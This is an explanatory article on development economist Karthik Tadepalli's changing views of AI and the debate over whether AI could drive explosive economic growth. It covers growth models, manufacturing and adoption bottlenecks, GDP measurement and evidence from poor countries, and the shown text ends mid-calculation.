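# Karthik Tadepalli on AI and explosive economic growth

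## Who Karthik Tadepalli is and how his view of AI has changed

Karthik Tadepalli is a development economist, who studies how poor countries become richer. He writes on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of helping others. He also writes his own blog, Beyond Imitation, which he describes as covering technological progress, global development and the economic effects of AI. All three subjects bear on whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, a question on which many economists disagree with many AI researchers. Tadepalli approaches it from development economics, where researchers often ask why existing technologies have raised incomes much more in some countries than in others.

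### Career

Tadepalli grew up in Bangalore and studied mathematics and economics at the University of Pennsylvania before starting a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. An early profile, the Becker Friedman Institute's *Karthik Tadepalli*, lists his research interests as technology and innovation in developing countries, the frictions that hold back their trade, and their energy markets. During his PhD, he worked as a consultant researcher for GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar.

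His forum posts from those years reflect the same interests. They include a 2022 piece on climate adaptation in low-income countries, a proposal to pay farmers not to burn their crops, a 2023–2024 series on growth in poor countries, and a September 2024 reading list on growth theory. None of the titles he lists between June 2022 and January 2025 mentions AI, which fits what he later admitted about his opinion of it.

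He then became a fellow of the Roots of Progress Institute, which trains people to write about technological progress. The institute's profile of him, *Karthik Tadepalli*, dates from when he was still finishing his doctorate and describes his plans for his blog. He thought that development economists study how poor countries catch up but ignore technology policy, while people who study progress look overwhelmingly at rich countries. He meant to fill that gap by asking how much technological self-sufficiency matters and how innovation in China or India differs from innovation in the West.

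He has since completed it. By 2026 he was a research scholar at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI. His staff page, GovAI's *Karthik Tadepalli*, lists his field as the economic effects of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. He is interested in designing economic evaluations for AI models and in how AI will affect growth in developing countries.

### The argument for explosive growth

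Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. World output is the combined real GDP of all countries, or the value of everything they produce in a year, adjusted for price changes.

An economy that grows at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over ten years, the world economy would grow by a third at 3% and become nearly fourteen times as large at 30%. In a passage that appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the historian Ian Morris points out that even 3.5% growth would make the economy some thirty times its present size in a century. He adds that nobody could reach that size by making more of the same things. At 30% a year, the same increase would take about thirteen years.

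One of the most detailed explanations of why AI might cause explosive growth came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) asked whether growth above 30% a year could arrive by 2100. He started from two trends. Income per head in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, and if that continues, there will be no explosive growth. Over the last 10,000 years, however, growth has sped up. The world took thousands of years to go from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve that fits the long record reaches infinite output by 2047, which is as much a reason to distrust the curve as to expect explosive growth. Based on the data alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth nor count on it.

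To get further he needed a mechanism, and he found one in idea-based growth models, in which long-run growth comes from new ideas that everyone can use at once. In these models, for most of history, more ideas brought more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 the loop broke. Families in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra thinkers, and growth soon stopped accelerating. Advanced AI could close the loop again in three steps:

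1. AI systems do research in place of people, so the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of births.
2. The research yields new ideas, and the ideas raise output.
3. The extra output pays for more AI systems, which do more research.

Davidson also drew on models designed to explain the steady growth of the last century. Most of these, too, produce explosive growth once machines can substitute very well for workers. A textbook calculation shows roughly how. If machines do all the work, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what a unit of machinery yields in a year. People reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, so the stock of machines and output both grow at the rate sA − d. If people reinvest a quarter of output, 5% of machines wear out and the yield is one third, the economy grows at a little over 3% a year.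 To reach 30% with the same saving, the yield has to rise to 1.4, about four times as high, so a machine would have to produce well over its own value every year. The supply of workers doesn't appear in this formula, so with saving fixed, explosive growth depends on how far and how fast new technology can raise the yield of physical equipment.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He thought stagnation was highly plausible too, because population growth is slowing and, without AI, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as well. He reported a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He discounted it somewhat because the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and nobody had shown them the long-run acceleration in growth or told them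 how AI might continue it. He also considered the objections that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, that no single sector of the economy shows explosive growth, that research runs into diminishing returns, and that a few tasks that are hard to automate might hold back all the rest. He found some of these partly convincing.

The argument depends on AI substituting very effectively for people both in research and in producing goods and services. A person can become convinced of the first condition and still doubt the second.

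### The "nothingburger" comment

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for Open Philanthropy under its new name, went to an EA conference in 2015 and found that most people there wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. He wrote an article for Vox that treated this as a distraction from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, published in April 2026, Matthews (2026) called it extremely obvious that he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting, and he now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had believed.

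Matthews posted the essay on the EA Forum on 15 April, and an argument started in the comments. One reader granted that the AI safety community (the people who work on preventing disasters from advanced AI) had foreseen the technology, but doubted that their work had changed anything. The reader argued that companies wanted reliable products anyway and would have done much of the research themselves.

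Tadepalli disagreed about how much to concede, replying that the forecasts alone were "a huge update" for him. He had thought AI was a "nothingburger" and had found it "ludicrously optimistic" to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) by 2047. He now thinks the AI safety community was right about AI progress and, if anything, too pessimistic about its speed. He left aside how much the community has done about the risks, calling that "a different debate".

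The date of 2047 comes from the "bio anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, who estimated when AI would become transformative. Davidson explains that Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output up by about 20 to 30% a year. She gave it a chance of about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. In his comment, Tadepalli treats the report as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. He plainly concedes that these abilities are arriving sooner than he expected, but he doesn't mention growth or name the model or result that persuaded him. The comment shows that he now thinks more of AI than his older doubts about growth might suggest, but not that he has come to expect 30% growth.

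Matthews trusts the AI forecasters far more than he used to, but his first reaction to a prediction of 30% growth is still "extreme skepticism". In 2015 he would have dismissed it outright. He does not think such growth is the most likely outcome, and he does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon.

### Why fast AI need not mean explosive growth

The two opinions fit together because an economy is a chain of tasks, and AI may speed up some of them much more than others. A bottleneck is a slow-growing input that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. In an extreme case, every product needs many tasks in fixed proportions. If AI then automates half of the work, the workers who did that half move to the other half and output doubles, but it can't rise further however good AI becomes at the automated half. More generally, if AI takes over a share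 a of the work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a), so automating 90% of the work allows at most a tenfold rise. That is about 8% growth a year if it takes thirty years, and about 29% if it takes nine. Much of the disagreement over explosive growth is therefore about how much of the work AI will be unable to automate, and for how long.

Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), tried to measure this from past data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They divided the work of key American sectors into tasks and compared machines with people on each task. They found that the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They argue that the gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from slowly improving humans to quickly improving machines. The tasks left to humans, which they call weak links, restrain explosive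 growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that the paper projects output 4% higher by 2040, or less than 0.3% a year, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and their dates are more doubtful than their mechanism. They reason from past automation, so someone who expects AI to take over tasks many times faster has little reason to accept 2100. Davidson's case rests on that expectation. He argues that if automation is fast enough, capital and technology can drive accelerating growth without more workers. The weak links do not refute his argument, but they show how much automation it needs, and AI that is superb at research but mediocre at everything physical would not provide enough.

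Bottlenecks also occur in AI research, at the first step of Davidson's loop. Tadepalli's essays on this subject, listed on his Roots of Progress Institute profile, include "R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration" and "How could we ban recursive self-improvement?" R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for research and development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing better AI systems, which then design even better ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes full recursive self-improvement as systems that build their own successors, and warns that it might increase the risk of humans losing control.

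In the spring of 2026, people disagreed about whether something like this had already begun. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and followed it two months later with Mythos, a significantly stronger model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute was a more plausible explanation than a feedback loop. Anthropic's researchers guessed that Mythos made them about four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure nearer 1.6. But researchers also need chips to run experiments, and they don't get more chips by working faster. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour therefore speeds up AI progress only about 1.2-fold, and Anthropic estimated that even the fourfold gain would less than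 double the pace. Todd still thought that if trends merely continued, they could bring an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, within three or four years.

Tadepalli set out his own doubts about explosive growth in the September 2024 reading list, at least a year and a half before the "nothingburger" comment. They concern the other half of Davidson's condition, which is what has to happen after a person or an AI has an idea before the economy produces more.

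## Why new ideas need machines and firms before they raise growth

Tadepalli wrote the reading list for a friend who wanted growth theory that an ordinary EA could apply to AI or poverty. It has nine papers, most with a paragraph or two of his opinion. He chose three for what they imply about AI. One is about ideas, one about the equipment that new technology needs, and one about the firms that have to adopt it.

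### Ideas, machines and firms

Economists used to explain growth by the accumulation of machines, but accumulation alone runs into diminishing returns and can't keep incomes rising for centuries. Idea-based growth models became standard because they solved this problem. Paul Romer's model put ideas at the centre, since people can reuse an idea without limit. Tadepalli keeps this kind of model on his list because learning it helps people understand the mechanics of the others. But he calls it "overrated by EAs" and doubts that it applies well to AI or global development.

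Tadepalli thinks that EAs who work on AI took much of their thinking from a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They extended the idea-based model so that machines could automate both production and research. In his summary, automating production has a modest effect, in line with recent American experience, and AI changes growth dramatically only when it automates research. He says that Davidson based his model of AI takeoff speed "quite heavily" on this paper. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a little of the world's work to doing nearly all of it.

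Tadepalli contrasts it with a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu. In a capital-embodied growth model like theirs, new technology raises output only once somebody builds it into machines and other equipment. As Tadepalli writes, "We don't fly on the idea of an airplane." Machines take over tasks from people and also get better at the tasks they already do. Economists avoided such models for decades because a theorem by Hirofumi Uzawa seemed to prove that better machines could not produce the steady growth that the United States has had for 200 years. Jones and Liu found a way around the theorem. As Jones and Tonetti explain, automation raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, while better machines lower it. The two effects can cancel out, and growth can stay steady even when automation is far from complete.

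Tadepalli reasons that if ideas have to become equipment before they raise growth, AI's effect on growth is limited by the productivity of manufacturing, not only by AI's ability to produce ideas. Growth would stay slow even with a thousand new inventions if factories couldn't make them efficiently. This also implies that advanced robots might do more for growth than AI systems that only think. He doesn't estimate how much manufacturing would limit growth, and he left the fuller defence of his view for "another day".

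Past growth gives him some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, American private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain.) The 87% is rough, because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic". Their model also doesn't treat ideas and machines as competing sources of growth, because new ideas are what make the machines better.

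A 2003 paper by Klette and Kortum adds firms to the list. In its model, companies do research to improve an existing product and take the market from whoever sold the old version. On this view, AI raises growth only when firms put the improvement into something they sell. Tadepalli mentions that workers could weaken the effect by resisting AI tools or by carrying on as before out of habit.

Adoption can lag even when nobody resists. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies growth and AI, gave an example in an interview with Epoch AI, a nonprofit that researches AI's future. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI model might have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. A task-by-task count would show that AI could do half of this work,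 but using it saves no time until it can also handle the call. Trammell infers that the gains from AI may come later and more suddenly than such counts suggest.

Competition should shorten the delay. Davidson has argued that people who use expert AI advisers will do so well that others copy them, and in a model where firms displace each other, a slow company can lose its market to a faster one. But Trammell points out that in such models, companies pay for research because they expect to stay ahead for a while. If rivals overtake every new product within months, new products may no longer be worth developing. He sees a hint of this in the market for AI models, where customers quickly switch to whichever company has the best one.

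### How much a bottleneck holds back

A small formula shows what a manufacturing bottleneck does. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Tadepalli. Let I stand for usable ideas and M for the capacity to manufacture, both starting at 1, and let output be

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/M)

Output then also starts at 1. If AI raises I to 1,000 and M stays where it is, output only doubles. If M then rises to 10, output reaches about 20.

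As with partial automation, the bottleneck limits the size of the gain but not its speed. If output doubles in two years, it grows 41% a year, which is explosive growth for those two years. Once ideas are no longer scarce, output is roughly twice M and grows as fast as manufacturing capacity.

The height of the cap depends on how well a plentiful input can substitute for a scarce one. Economists describe this with a substitution parameter, ρ, which is −1 in the formula above. The further ρ is below zero, the lower the cap. If half of the inputs become unlimited and the other half stay fixed, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 4 when ρ is −0.5.

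Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed about the size of this cap when Jones reviewed Davidson's 2021 report. Jones calculated that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income per head by only 50%. Davidson took −0.5 as a standard value and got a fourfold rise. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that higher cap in a little over five years. Jones thought 30% growth very unlikely, but found a limited period of it, such as a decade, more plausible than growth that continued at that rate indefinitely.

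Robots could also raise M itself. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the models economists use for this question and found that automating production alone, so that machines build more machines, would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. This means that Tadepalli's bottleneck lasts only as long as factories need people. It also fits his suspicion that production matters more than his readers who focus on ideas suppose.

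Natural resources would still slow growth, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek note that resources account for less than 5% of income. In their model, if that share is 5% and machines do all the work, growth settles at twenty times the rate of technological improvement, compared with about one and a half times today. Technology that improves by 1% a year would then produce 20% growth. The result is weaker if robots can build robots but consumers still want services that need people, because the need for human labour then limits consumption however many robots there are.

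Jones doubts that more machines would always help. Self-driving cars replace the driver, but adding more of them doesn't get anybody across town faster and may worsen traffic. Faster travel needs a new kind of vehicle, and inventions need experiments, which also require equipment. If an AI system asked for a bigger particle collider to test its theories, he writes, we would wait quite a while for the result. So equipment can limit the supply of ideas as well as their use.

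### What GDP would record

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) explains that statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose a product with 5% of spending doubles its productivity and output in a year, while everything else improves by 2%. Using the shares at the start of the year, real GDP rises by about 6.9%. If the product has only 1% of spending, real GDP rises by about 3%, even though the technical achievement is the same.

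Rapid progress tends to shrink that share because it makes a product cheap. Benjamin Jones's favourite example is corn, 3.5 million pounds of which a farmer in Illinois harvested in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. Yet agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year, but American productivity growth seemed, if anything, to be slowing when Jones wrote the review. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so on the formula above, infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. In the manufacturing example, the share of ideas in the value of output likewise falls from half at the start to 0.1% once I reaches 1,000, and doubling them again adds about 0.05% to output.

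Trammell thinks new products cause a deeper problem. He imagines an economy that makes only food, and makes 5% more of it every year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But they spend more and more of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If AI invents many new things whose supply grows slowly at first, measured growth could stay ordinary while life changed enormously.

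Prices can also distort the figures in the other direction. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, is growing by more than 2,000% a year. Suppose AI takes 1% of spending in each of two successive years, while its adjusted quantity rises 21-fold and everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 22% at the first year's prices but by 3% at the second year's. Statisticians can use a method between the two, but with changes this large the choice greatly affects measured growth.

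This makes Tadepalli's argument hard to test against GDP alone. Slow growth after a burst of AI inventions could mean that factories hadn't kept up, or that people had moved their spending to new things. His reading list doesn't discuss how GDP is measured.

Trammell still takes explosive growth seriously. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, aspects of government or the human touch, will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

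### Models in which growth explodes anyway

Several researchers have tried to show that bottlenecks are weaker than economists think, though they are answering economists in general rather than Tadepalli directly. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections, including production bottlenecks and regulation, against three forces that favor explosive growth. An AI workforce could grow very fast, it could restore increasing returns to scale (so that doubling every input more than doubles output), and automating many tasks in a short time would make output jump, as in the fast doubling of the manufacturing example. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at "about even", and they warn that their argument applies models to conditions in which no one has seen them work.

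Epoch AI later built a simulation called GATE, which links investment in AI to automation and growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. GATE's default value for ρ is −0.65, which implies a real bottleneck, since by the formula above, making half of the inputs unlimited would raise output about 2.9-fold. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak.

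GATE is a strong answer to the claim that a few unautomated tasks must keep growth near 3%, but a weaker one to Tadepalli. His two worries are the spread of technology through the economy and the robotics needed for manual work, and Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE does not explicitly model either. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little and partly as a sign that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. GATE also assumes that some amount of computing power would automate everything, then interpolates to estimate how much work AI could do with less, a step that Trammell called "totally made up" in his interview with Epoch AI.

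*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) models two feedback loops. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (growth that accelerates without limit) within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli asks whether it can advance that fast in sectors where each step needs new equipment.

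Research itself may have a speed limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines the limits on running many researchers side by side. Trammell similarly argues that more engineers would improve an assembly line faster, but even an infinite number could achieve only so much in five minutes. He adds that AI systems might share information much better than people do, which would raise the limit.

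Charles Jones takes the other side of this dispute. He writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. In simulations that Jones and Tonetti published in March 2026, the results depend heavily on the pace of automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, so even a leading model of weak links can produce explosive growth. Bayesian Investor notes in a critical blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), that growth in this faster scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come earlier than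 Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by then.

### What a growth model can prove

An economist who commented on Tadepalli's list called production functions, the formulas that relate inputs such as labour and machines to output, "a form of surrender". The commenter argued that these formulas let economists avoid describing actual technologies and the ways industries supply each other, and thought most growth models were remote from both policy and forecasting.

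Tadepalli describes growth theory as mathematical storytelling and says that writing a model "never proves anything to be true". Economists often choose an assumption because it produces the result they want. His example is the Cobb-Douglas function, a common formula for combining labour and capital. Economists adopted it because capital's share of costs once seemed constant, and the formula keeps it constant. Few of them believe that factories really work that way.

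By that standard, the capital-embodied model doesn't prove that AI will leave growth slow, and faster growth later would do little to discredit it. Jones and Liu showed that it could reproduce two centuries of steady growth, which is a reason to take it seriously as an account of the past. AI that could do factory work would break with that past. The same caution applies to the predictions of a singularity within six years and an explosion around 2060. Each date follows from an assumption about the pace of automation, which the models don't test. Potlogea and Ho say they designed GATE for qualitative insight and consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

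Growth models are better at showing what need not happen than at forecasting what will. Trammell calls economic theory "primarily a destructive project", most useful for finding exceptions to things that seem obvious. Tadepalli draws on Jones and Liu for a case where plentiful ideas don't bring fast growth, and GATE shows that growth can be fast despite bottlenecks. To forecast growth, Trammell would wait until AI has fully taken over some kinds of work and extrapolate from the record. He praises the evaluator METR for starting to do this with the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a forecast based on Tadepalli's argument would require a similar record for factories and for the firms that would have to run them differently.

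## What poor countries show about turning technology into income

Poor countries have a long record of farms and firms not using useful technology that already exists. Tadepalli summarised the research on this in three EA Forum posts, *What we know about economic growth in LMICs* (low- and middle-income countries), the last of them published in February 2024. He wrote them for people looking for ways to speed up growth. The posts are not about AI, but they are his most detailed account of how knowledge fails to become income. In his reading list, he complains that standard growth models mostly assume such problems don't exist.

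### Leaving the farm

The first post, Tadepalli's *What do we really know about growth in LMICs?* (2023), is about sectoral transformation, the movement of workers from farming into industry and services as a country grows richer. About 45% of Indian workers farm, compared with 2% of American workers, yet the United States produces more food per person. Better farm technology should free workers for factories, but Tadepalli finds the evidence mixed. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender concluded that the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops in the later twentieth century, raised incomes dramatically. Moscona found no gain in income and a fall in urbanisation. Tadepalli thinks both studies have serious flaws. He believes new farm technology moves people off the land if it saves labour or the country trades little. Where farmers can export, higher yields may give them a reason to stay.

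Farms in rich countries use 300 to 800 times as much machinery and purchased supplies as farms in poor ones. Boppart and colleagues estimate that this difference explains two thirds of the productivity gap. These goods also cost more in poor countries, and Tadepalli suggests this may be because local manufacturing is unproductive. This resembles his later argument about AI and factories, since a tractor design doesn't help a farmer until someone can build the tractor cheaply.

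Skills also matter. Porzio and colleagues found that half of the movement out of farming comes from young people whose first job is outside farming, and they attribute about 20% of the worldwide shift to education. Hamory and colleagues compared adults' pay before and after they switched, and found a gain of only 8–40% of the average wage gap between farming and other work. Tadepalli infers that the gap mostly reflects differences in skill and that barriers to moving are small. He calls this settled in the main text but "not a settled question" in a footnote.

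People who leave farming now mostly go into services, where productivity has usually grown more slowly than in manufacturing. Coelli found that new universities in China moved people from farms into services and that this shift slowed income growth.

In the comments, a reader asked whether the colonising countries had a first-mover advantage. Tadepalli replied that latecomers benefit from not having to reinvent modern technology. (The forum's curator names him as the post's author, and the reader thanked "Karthik" for the answer.) When London set out to end cholera in the nineteenth century, nobody knew what caused disease, but Britain had a state that could enforce health rules. He wrote that poor countries today have "1000x more knowledge than rich countries did a century ago" (a figure of speech), but "all kinds of problems with turning that knowledge into prosperity". He thought the net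 effect of developing late was too vague to determine.

### Firms that stay small

Tadepalli thinks firms are the most useful place to look for the causes of slow growth. He repeated the findings of his second post in *Want Growth?*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. A chart by Hsieh and Klenow "radicalized" him. American firms that survive ten years have on average tripled their workforce, while Indian firms that survive twenty have added about 20%. About 97% of Indian firms have fewer than ten employees, too few to run a steel mill or spread the fixed cost of modern equipment.

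One reason good firms in poor countries stay small is that they can't reach many customers. Jensen and Miller studied boatbuilders in the Indian state of Kerala, where fishermen used to buy from the builder in their own village, however bad the boats were. After mobile phones spread, fishermen sold their catch in more villages and saw other builders' work. Within six years the number of boatbuilders had fallen by 60%, and the best ones had grown.

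Firms also fail to use methods that would raise their profits. Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms free management consulting, and profits rose by more than the advice would have cost. Most of the firms had been in business for over twenty years, and the methods were no secret, but the owners hadn't heard of many of them and doubted that others would work.

Machines alone may not help for long. In the 1950s the Soviet Union sent China industrial equipment and engineers to teach people how to use it. By the time the two countries fell out, some plants had received both machines and training, and others only machines. Giorcelli and Li found that the plants with only machines lost their advantage within twenty years, about as long as the machines lasted, while the plants that also got training stayed more productive for decades. Firms also tend to upgrade in small steps, and Tadepalli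 concludes that jumping straight from primitive to advanced technology doesn't seem to work.

### Workers without stable jobs

In his third post, Tadepalli argues that much self-employment in developing countries is hidden unemployment. Official unemployment there is about 5–6%, but 55% of workers are self-employed, and 80% are in the poorest countries. Donovan and colleagues found that self-employed people move into wage jobs about as often as unemployed people do, and for similar pay. Breza and colleagues estimated that at least 24% of self-employment in Indian villages during the slack farming season exists only because people can't find jobs. Tadepalli applies that share to a whole low-income country, a step he calls heroic, and estimates a true unemployment rate of 25%.

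Wages don't fall far enough to create the missing jobs. Kaur found that pay in Indian villages rises after good rains but doesn't drop after bad ones. Social pressure may be part of the cause, since workers were 25 percentage points more likely to accept a wage 10% below the usual rate when the employer offered it in private.

People in poor countries who do have jobs also learn less from them. Pay roughly doubles over a working life in rich countries but rises by only about half in poor ones. Workers in poor countries often leave or lose a good job within months, so employers have little reason to train them. Tadepalli attributes about a third of the difference in wage growth to education and another third to training. Without trained workers, a firm may get little lasting benefit from better equipment, as happened with the Soviet machines.

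### How small differences become large ones

One general explanation for some of this, from the development part of his reading list, is misallocation, the loss of output when less productive firms hold capital and workers that more productive firms could use. If one more worker would add $10,000 of output a year at one firm and only $2,000 at another, moving a worker from the second to the first adds $8,000 a year without any new technology. In an efficient market, workers would keep moving until the difference disappeared, but political favours and uneven regulation can preserve it. Hsieh and Klenow's 2009 model treats these as hidden subsidies and taxes on particular firms.

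Tadepalli reports that ending all misallocation would raise productivity in India and China two to three times. Hsieh and Klenow calculated smaller gains of 86–115% for China and 100–128% for India, so productivity would roughly double, and only in manufacturing, the sector they studied. American manufacturing would gain 30–43% by the same method. If misallocation in China and India fell only to the American level, China would gain 30–50% and India 40–60%. Tadepalli warns that the method could overstate misallocation because, for example, errors in firms' accounts can look like real differences between firms.

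Even a threefold gain would leave most of the gap, since he puts American incomes at 6 to 30 times those in the two countries. He therefore turns to a 2011 paper by Charles Jones on how an economy can magnify small differences. Sectors buy from each other: power stations need steel, and steelworks need power. Suppose half of each sector's inputs come from other sectors, and one country is twice as productive as another in every sector. With equal inputs it would produce twice as much. But those products are also inputs, and doubling half of the inputs raises output by a further factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41. That extra output raises it again by 2^(1/4), and so on:

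2^(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2² = 4

A twofold gap in productivity becomes a fourfold gap in income, and a threefold gap becomes a ninefold one. Jones also includes bottlenecks, which widen the income gap further.

Tadepalli doesn't apply this to AI, but the same multiplication would increase AI's benefits. If AI made every sector 20% more productive, output would rise by 44%, because 1.2² is 1.44. If it did so only in sectors accounting for half of production, output would rise by about 20%, and by less if the other half supplied something irreplaceable.

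### From poor countries to AI

Tadepalli has published little on AI in developing countries, and GovAI lists no publications by him. Under his first post, a reader suggested that instant translation might let poor countries export services without fluent English. Someone, probably Tadepalli, replied that poor countries would adopt AI much later than rich ones, as they do most technologies, partly because automation saves more money where wages are high. This commenter concluded that AI would not have a "first order impact" on poor countries' service sectors. If Tadepalli wrote the reply, he probably did so before admitting that he had underestimated AI.

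In *How two research institutes, founded in 1973, changed Taiwan and Brazil*, an interview on the podcast Ideas in Development, Tadepalli argued that a country needs skilled people to absorb foreign technology. Taiwan's institute licensed chip designs from the American company RCA and sent engineers to work in RCA's factories. Its demonstration plant then produced chips at a higher yield than RCA's own, and some of those engineers went on to lead TSMC, now the world's most advanced chipmaker. In Brazil, advisers had taught American farming methods since the 1950s, but the farmers they advised did no better than others. Brazil's institute spent about 20% of its budget in its first decade sending staff abroad for doctorates. It then developed soil treatments and soybeans suited to the tropical interior, which now grows about 70% of the country's soybeans. Tadepalli concedes that these are two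 successes and that nobody studies the institutes that quietly failed.

Other economists also emphasise the ability to use technology. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, list weak education, poor management and a mismatch between frontier technology and local needs among the obstacles. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that whether AI helps poor countries catch up depends more on capacity than on access to it. Mousa (2026), in *We don't know why Malawi is poor*, draws a conclusion about forecasting, which Tadepalli's series does not. Farm technology has improved greatly without bringing the expected growth in many poor countries, and she thinks forecasters need to explain that before they predict that AI will do better.

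This is good evidence against assuming that an available technology will soon raise incomes everywhere. Some 600 million Africans, for example, still have no electricity. But the evidence is much weaker for the United States, where AI would have its first large effects. American firms grow or close, American workers have more schooling, and Hsieh and Klenow found less misallocation there. Rich countries can also be slow to adopt technology, but the evidence for that comes from their own history rather than Malawi's. American factories, for instance, took about forty years to switch to electric motors.

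AI might also remove some of the obstacles. Phones led Kerala's boatbuilding industry to reorganise in a few years because the obstacle was a lack of information. AI could give a small textile firm the advice that Bloom's consultants gave, or help a plant that can't find engineers. But owners who distrusted good advice from people might also distrust it from AI, and firms would still need roads and power lines.

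### What ten years' delay would cost

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, 2026) estimates how much welfare poor countries might lose by adopting AI late. It assumes that AI speeds up growth in the leading economies, including China, and that poor countries get the same boost later. Its author sets out the mathematics in a technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). In the central case, the leading economies automate all remaining work over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

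Latham-Proença bases the ten-year delay on Comin and Mestieri's study of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The slowest adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. Adoption delays have shrunk over two centuries, but countries increasingly differ in how heavily they use a technology once they have it, so he adds a few years. He also attributes the delay to cost. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but loses $48,000 if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country, and their cost halves every three years, they take about ten years to become worth buying there.

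The cost of the delay depends on the extra growth, B, and the length of the delay, D. Once both paths have received the full boost, incomes without the delay exceed incomes with it by a factor of

e^(B × D) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

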